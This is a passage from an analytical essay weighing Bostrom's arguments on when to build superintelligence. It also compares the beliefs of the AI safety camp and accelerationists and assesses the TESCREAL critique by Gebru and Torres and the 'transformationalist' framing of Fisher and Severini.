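Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally gain more from an early launch, and that a planner who gave extra weight to the worst off would hurry more. Putting each person's own chance of dying into the first formula shows how widely their interests differ. At a 20% risk of extinction, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should accept a year's delay only if it cuts the risk by at least 8 percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, a cut of less than 0.06 points is enough, so no single launch date suits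 them both.

Häggström's rule has a drawback too. A healthy majority could keep dying people from a treatment they badly want without asking for their consent. Still, failing to rescue people differs from exposing them to a new danger they haven't agreed to. Doctors may not give a healthy man a drug with a one-in-five chance of killing him, even if it would raise the average life expectancy on the ward.

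Bostrom makes some use of the same distinction. One commenter noted that in his simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone scores the same as certainly killing 97% of people to give the rest long lives. Bostrom answered that the model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that killing people may differ morally from letting technology progress. His answer is reasonable, but a company that launches a machine with a known risk of extinction does more than let technology progress.

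### Does waiting make it safer?

The discussion so far has assumed that *r* is positive, but a real pause might do nothing or make things worse. Bostrom lists fourteen ways it could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A short pause might become a permanent ban, and enforcing it might require a totalitarian state.

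A critic in the same discussion replied that most of the list describes pauses that fail, not faults in a pause that works. That's true, but people have to decide whether to push for a pause before they know whether it will work. Suppose a campaign for a year's delay is equally likely to cut the risk by 3 percentage points or to raise it by 2 by letting careless developers take the lead. On average, it cuts the risk by 0.5 points. At a starting risk of 20%, someone who counts only existing people needs a cut of 0.55 points to justify the delay, so they should narrowly reject the campaign. Someone who gives the future any real weight should accept it.

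Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which a leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, much as in Alexander's Plan C, because it needs no new enforcement and ends by itself. But he thinks any current lead is a few months, shorter than many of the waits he recommends. An international ban could last much longer, but has a greater risk of never ending. He says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

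Research could also fail to lower the risk even if everyone stops, as MIRI's record suggests. Someone who expects that would have to justify waiting by a very high *p*, or by the hope that smarter researchers or better tools will raise *r* later.

### Could lesser AI deliver the cures?

The 55 million deaths count against delay only if preventing them requires superintelligence. If AI systems that pose little danger could design drugs that halved the death rate, the safety gain needed to justify a year's delay would halve too.

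Bostrom tested an extreme case where the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI becomes possible. If AGI were available now with an 80% risk, the best pause would grow from about six years to 18, or to 34 for people who discount the future less. At a 5% risk, it would grow only from about four months to five. One critic objected that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The objection seems right, because the chance of a medical breakthrough in the next few decades affects how much people lose by waiting.

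Bostrom doubts that weaker AI would cut deaths quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. But a superintelligence's treatments might also need trials, factories and hospitals. He could reply that a superintelligence would get through all this much faster. How much delay matters would then depend on how much faster it would cut deaths than the best medicine people could develop without it, which he doesn't estimate.

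Several readers brought up cryonics, favoured by many Extropians, which means freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it works, people who die during the delay may not have lost their chance. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would be a reason to wait longer. He thinks there is a somewhat decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but pointed out that hardly anyone signs up.

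## What do the two camps still share, and where do they part?

Bostrom and his critics disagreed about how long to wait for superintelligence, but hardly any of them doubted that it was coming or that it might end ageing. Most people would find those assumptions stranger than any of the arguments about timing. The safety camp and the accelerationists still share several such beliefs, and some outside critics think they share nearly everything.

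Neither camp has a creed, and what people wrote in the 1990s is weak evidence of what they think now. Statements from 2025 and 2026 are better evidence, though most come from well-known people who may not share the views of others in their camp.

### Six beliefs they might share

Both camps think superintelligence is possible. In 2025 MIRI's staff argued that AI progress won't stop at the human level. In an October 2026 post, Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He was comparing humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The post appears in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), by the philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of both camps.

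They agree less about whether superintelligence is near, and their views don't divide by camp. Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within a year, while Daniel Kokotajlo sees a 50% chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. On the other side, Max More said in January that language models were running into limits, and Verdon thinks the physics of computing rules out a machine that improves itself overnight.

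Scott Alexander seems to think superintelligence will decide the whole future. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Torres quotes, he contrasts giving scientists time to solve alignment with banning smarter-than-human AI forever, which he says would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Musk's bootloader comparison gives superintelligence much the same importance. Verdon differs a little, because he sees AI as the latest step in a process as old as life and doesn't expect one machine to settle everything.

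Prominent people in both camps want to overcome death and the limits of the body. More has proposed a version of accelerationism aimed at longer lives, and Yudkowsky said in January that he had some hope for making humans smarter. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who fits neither camp neatly, as writing that digital copies of human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations".

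Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, emphasizes a June 2025 interview in which Peter Thiel hesitated before agreeing that the human race should survive. Thiel then said that people should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. The question is ambiguous for someone who hopes that people will become something else, so his hesitation may be less damning than it looks.

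Many newer members of the safety camp don't have these transhumanist hopes, and people don't need them to fear that AI could soon kill them. Bernie Sanders came to the subject through his concern for working people. Ozy Brennan writes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that it isn't unusual for effective altruists to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

The same goes for filling the universe with minds. Musk plainly wants this. Torres, in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, says Verdon and Yudkowsky both want a civilisation spread over many galaxies, with structures around the stars to collect their energy. That fits Verdon's founding notes and Yudkowsky's older writing, but Torres mostly paraphrases them. Even on LessWrong, one commenter on the essay was very sceptical that a Singularity on Earth would lead to the maximum conquest of space.

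The shared belief that has weakened most is that a small technical group sees what is coming before anyone else. Yudkowsky once ranked people by how calmly they could contemplate the Singularity, but by 2023 he trusted the public's first reaction over the industry's. Some of the old attitude remains. According to Torres, Jacob Coxon, who publicly resigned from Anthropic in 2026, suggested to the television host Jon Stewart that people would eventually come around to his view of the future. Torres replies that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital beings to take over, which may be roughly right, though Torres cites no survey.

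Accelerationists distrust central experts on principle, but Verdon and bayeslord showed confidence in their own insight when they claimed to have read the will of the universe in the laws of thermodynamics.

| Belief | Safety camp | Accelerationists | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is near | Divided | Divided | No common view |
| It will decide the whole future | Mostly yes | Divided: Musk yes, Verdon not in one step | Partly |
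| People should overcome death and biological limits | Divided: the founders yes, many newcomers have no such aim | Mostly yes, though Verdon cares little about immortality | Among the leaders |
| Minds should fill the universe | Divided in the same way | Mostly yes | Among the leaders |
| A small technical group sees this first | Divided, and less confident than in 2000 | Divided: they distrust experts but trust their own theory | Weakly |

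### Four points of division

Orthogonality, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, comes closest to separating the camps. The safety camp accepts it almost unanimously. Some accelerationists reject it, including the one Liron Shapira interviewed in 2026, and so do many of the people journalists now call AI successionists, who want AIs to inherit the world from us. Sigal Samuel, in a Vox definition quoted by Torres, writes that they believe AIs could become our moral superiors, and that it is therefore wrong even to align them with human values. Yudkowsky held a very similar view in 1996.

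An accelerationist can accept orthogonality and still expect ordinary training, competition between firms or the variety of AIs to produce tolerable goals. Verdon relies on competition, and Max More relies on variety. The two camps still disagree about how likely AIs are to have good goals if nobody first works out how to specify them.

The two camps divide less neatly over the speed of takeoff. Accelerationists such as Verdon mostly reject an overnight jump to superintelligence. They rely on competitors to keep each other in check, which such a jump would prevent. Yudkowsky's fears used to depend heavily on an overnight jump, but many people in the safety camp now plan for a takeoff lasting months, as Alexander does in Plan C. Expecting a slow takeoff doesn't make someone an accelerationist, since people could also lose control gradually.

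The camps have moved far from their common libertarian past on markets and states. MIRI wants governments to halt the technology and Amodei wants laws that could block dangerous models, while Verdon would prefer no AI regulation for now.

The American government has complicated this division by entering the dispute. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, reports that on 16 September an X account linked to the Department of War posted that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Accelerationists may welcome the insult to their opponents, but a government that dislikes effective altruists can still want to control AI. Verdon would have reason to fear a military whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's.

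Accelerationists disagree among themselves about whether it would be a loss if machines replaced us. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called Musk's post terrifying, and Dean Ball of OpenAI publicly asked Marc Andreessen whether he believed Musk was right about a "successor species". In his manifesto, Andreessen shows little interest in replacing people.

Torres quotes Yudkowsky saying on a podcast that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off". This echoes his earlier writing about the Shiva-Singularity. He no longer expects humanity's successors to be good, but he still seems to think that good enough ones could be worth sacrificing humanity for.

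Suppose two people both value a flourishing machine civilisation at 100, humanity carrying on much as it is at 10, and a universe of paperclip factories at zero. If they build superintelligence now, the expected value is

chance that the machines are worth having × 100

and building beats carrying on when that chance is above 10%. Someone who puts it at 90% gets 90 and wants to start immediately. Someone who puts it at 2% gets 2 and wants to stop. The numbers are invented, but two people really can have identical values and demand opposite policies.

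| Question | Safety camp | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| Can a brilliant mind have worthless goals? | Yes, almost unanimously | Divided: some deny it, others expect competition to deal with it |
| Will AI improve itself very suddenly? | Divided between days, months and longer | Mostly no |
| Markets or states? | Mostly states, but divided over a halt | Mostly markets |
| Would it be a loss if machines replaced us? | Yes if they don't share our values; divided if they do | Divided |

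### The TESCREAL thesis

The best-known outside critics of both camps are Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Their 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", takes its name from the initials of seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (Goertzel's version, whose followers hope to spread minds through the universe), rationalism (the movement for clearer thinking that Yudkowsky founded), effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

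Gebru and Torres wanted to know why so many organisations are trying to build AGI at all. Their argument, as Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises it, runs roughly like this:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism.
2. The other ideologies have intimate connections to transhumanism, and their communities overlap.
3. The eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ, are still widespread in those communities.
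4. These ideologies drive the race to build AGI.
5. **So** the push for AGI continues the eugenic tradition and harms the people whom eugenicists looked down on.

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible, in theory, to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres doubt that the second wave has dropped the prejudices of the first, as its proponents claim, and they treat the TESCREAL ideologies as the best example of that second wave.

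They argue that hope for an AI utopia and fear of an AI apocalypse both make AGI seem like the most important thing in the world. They add that talk of extinction lets a company present itself as humanity's guardian while its current products exploit workers, use enormous resources and harm marginalised groups. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's institute DAIR, quotes Torres's conclusion that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

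Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. In their paper's abstract, they conclude that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Engineers can test a system built for a definite purpose, but they can't design adequate tests for one that is supposed to do anything, so Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined systems instead. This is the strongest part of the paper. Companies do test general models for particular dangers, but that leaves many uses and situations they haven't thought of. Yudkowsky would agree that nobody should build AGI, though for different reasons.

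### Is it guilt by association?

The history in premise 2 is mostly sound. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and More argued on the same mailing list, and Thiel funded both the Singularity Institute and DeepMind. Torres also knows the movement from the inside, having been an active member from 2009 to 2019, according to *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026). Like Yudkowsky, Torres now harshly criticizes beliefs they used to hold.

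The history doesn't support what Gebru and Torres infer from it, because an idea's origins don't show whether it is true or whether people who hold it today share its founders' prejudices. Galton also pioneered the statistics of correlation, which economists and doctors now use without endorsing eugenics. The Extropians also differed from the first wave of eugenicists on coercion. Those eugenicists had governments sterilise people against their will, while the Extropian Principles told members to resist any state that tried to control their bodies.

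Torres replies that transhumanism is "eugenics on steroids", because the old eugenicists only wanted to perfect the human species, while transhumanists want to leave it behind. That is a fair description of the ambition, and choice is less of a safeguard if people who don't enhance themselves can no longer compete. But Torres's reply doesn't establish premise 3. Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by prominent figures and point to support for Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism. This is evidence about those people, but quotations can't show how common such views are among everyone the acronym covers, as a survey could.

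Torres also goes too far in premise 4 by saying that nobody can explain the race to superintelligence without mentioning all seven ideologies. Cosmism seems easy to leave out, since Goertzel's AGI project had little effect on the field. Baidu, Google and Microsoft also had ordinary commercial reasons for bidding for Geoffrey Hinton in 2012.

Torres concedes that calling TESCREAL a "term of abuse" isn't entirely inaccurate, because Gebru and Torres coined it for people they consider dangerous and, among other things, racist and sexist. A commenter under the essay complains that "transhumanism" would have described the same thing without the built-in accusation. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes went further and called the thesis a conspiracy theory. That seems unfair, because the thesis is about who influenced whom, and most of that is publicly documented.

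Brennan's reply to Torres is the most useful, partly because it starts by acknowledging what the two camps share. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume, for example, that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats similarly agree that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. But people can share the premises of a conversation without sharing an ideology, and Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies as believing the rest.

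### Are opposed policies a small difference?

In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres says the only significant difference between Yudkowsky and Verdon is that Yudkowsky wants superintelligence to share our values. Torres attributes their quarrel to the narcissism of small differences, the tendency of similar people to fight over trifles. This is Torres's answer to the objection that one camp wants to stop superintelligence and the other wants to hurry it.

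This is defensible as a comparison of their hopes for the distant future. But that one difference separates someone who would let governments bomb data centres from someone who wants a legal right to own computing power. In the example of the two people with identical values, it also determines whether everyone lives or dies, if the pessimist is right about the odds.

The comparison is more awkward because Torres, as Brennan points out, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore much closer than Verdon to Yudkowsky's view of what governments should do now.

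Torres could fairly answer that the halts have different purposes. Yudkowsky wants time to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and Alexander's letter shows that he would regard never building it as a disaster. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) traces this to Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, which covers anything that prevents a great posthuman future, including a permanent ban on the technology. Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence for good, so its supporters may eventually have to argue about whether the ban should be permanent.

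Torres overstates the point by saying that the field traditionally understood an "aligned" AI to be simply one that brings about this utopia. In his 2023 Time article, Yudkowsky used a far lower standard, an AI that doesn't kill literally everyone.

Torres also calls both Yudkowsky and Verdon "pro-extinctionist", which blurs the difference between favouring extinction and accepting it as a last resort. Yudkowsky was describing what he would do if there were no other way, and a mother who would die to save her child isn't in favour of dying. Torres acknowledges that some people hold a "coexistence view", in which posthumans and ordinary humans live side by side, but thinks it is hopeless because posthumans would find us useless and want our resources. Yudkowsky fears a badly built AI for much the same reason. The argument is weaker for posthumans who began as people and might remain fond of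 their relatives.

### Researchers outside the tradition

Many people who work on AI safety have never had anything to do with the Extropians or their successors. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that safety research grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (nearly 1,300). The count doesn't measure beliefs about posthumans, but a field growing this fast has probably attracted many people interested in the jobs or the technical problems.

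Silva and Oduro accept the TESCREAL thesis, and they think AI safety has inherited its founders' priorities even if newcomers don't know it. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the AI ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Part of the gap comes from their method, since they put each paper in only one category and defined ethics to include discrimination, but a field that claims to protect humanity could still be expected to mention race more often.

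Torres counts people as TESCREALists only if they want to create posthumans. This answers the objection about outsiders, because it excludes a researcher who only wants chatbots to stop helping with bioweapons. It also shrinks the group, but by how much is disputed. Torres insists that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, while a LessWrong commenter would have guessed 5–10% of the adults there. Neither offers data, so it remains unclear whether the thesis describes an industry or a few hundred influential people.

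Wallens (2026) goes further in *Red Lines*, and reads the industry's warnings of a rogue AI apocalypse as cover for reactionary aims. From the other side, Andreessen similarly accuses company heads of talking about danger to get regulations that shut out competitors. Either accusation could be true of particular executives, but both are harder to believe of the AI company employees who endorsed Sanders's bill, which would outlaw what their employers are trying to build.

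### "Making AI Inevitable"

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) also put the hopeful and the fearful in one camp, but they don't link that camp to eugenics. They call anyone who expects AGI to transform society a "transformationalist". The opposing camp is the sceptics, who doubt that AI can or will live up to these expectations. On this view, the public argument about whether AGI will save or destroy us leaves out the earlier question of whether it will transform society at all.

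They trace the transformationalist case to singularitarianism, particularly to three mechanisms in Vinge's 1993 paper: accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and competition that makes people unwilling to stop. "Strong" transformationalists think these make the outcome inevitable, while "weak" ones think it is only likely. Bostrom is their example of the weak kind, because he says the outcome depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible.

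Ray Kurzweil made the most ambitious case for inevitability. Any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, but he argues a new one takes over each time, so overall progress stays exponential. He applies this pattern to the history of the universe and calls the Singularity our destiny. Fisher and Severini suspect that people who find this embarrassing have dropped Kurzweil's language but kept many of his assumptions.

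There is some evidence for that line of influence at the top of the industry. A New York Times profile from November 2026, quoted in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026), describes Amodei in 2007 telling a friend at Princeton about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and saying the singularity might happen in their lifetimes. He joined the AI field seven years later.

Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge alone can't settle whether AGI will transform society. The answer also depends on judgments about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run. They therefore object when politicians treat computer scientists' predictions as expert consensus. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, did so in 2023, less than two weeks after prominent researchers signed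 a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hinton, who signed it, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and says he is "mildly depressed".

The historian Henry Adams is a good example of why they warn about trends. In 1904 he noticed that coal output kept doubling, and he built a "Law of Acceleration" on it. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but coal production did not keep growing that way.

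But a belief with dubious origins can still be right. AI has improved a great deal since Fisher and Severini wrote, and the sceptics' case is harder to make now than it was in January 2025. The best evidence about what AI will do next comes from the systems themselves, which neither Vinge nor Kurzweil had seen when they made their predictions.

Another outside critic, Maréchal (2026), objects in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that the public debate treats AI's huge effects as settled fact and plays down the odder beliefs behind that forecast. She is right that people should be told about those beliefs, but they should also be told that the forecast doesn't depend on them. Someone can expect AI to change the economy without wanting to upload their mind.

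Fisher and Severini's most worrying point is that anyone who is sure that AGI will come, and that the first to build it will gain an enormous advantage, has a reason to race, whether or not the forecast is correct. Vinge used that competition as evidence that the Singularity would happen. A government or company that believes him adds to the competition, which makes his prediction more likely to come true.
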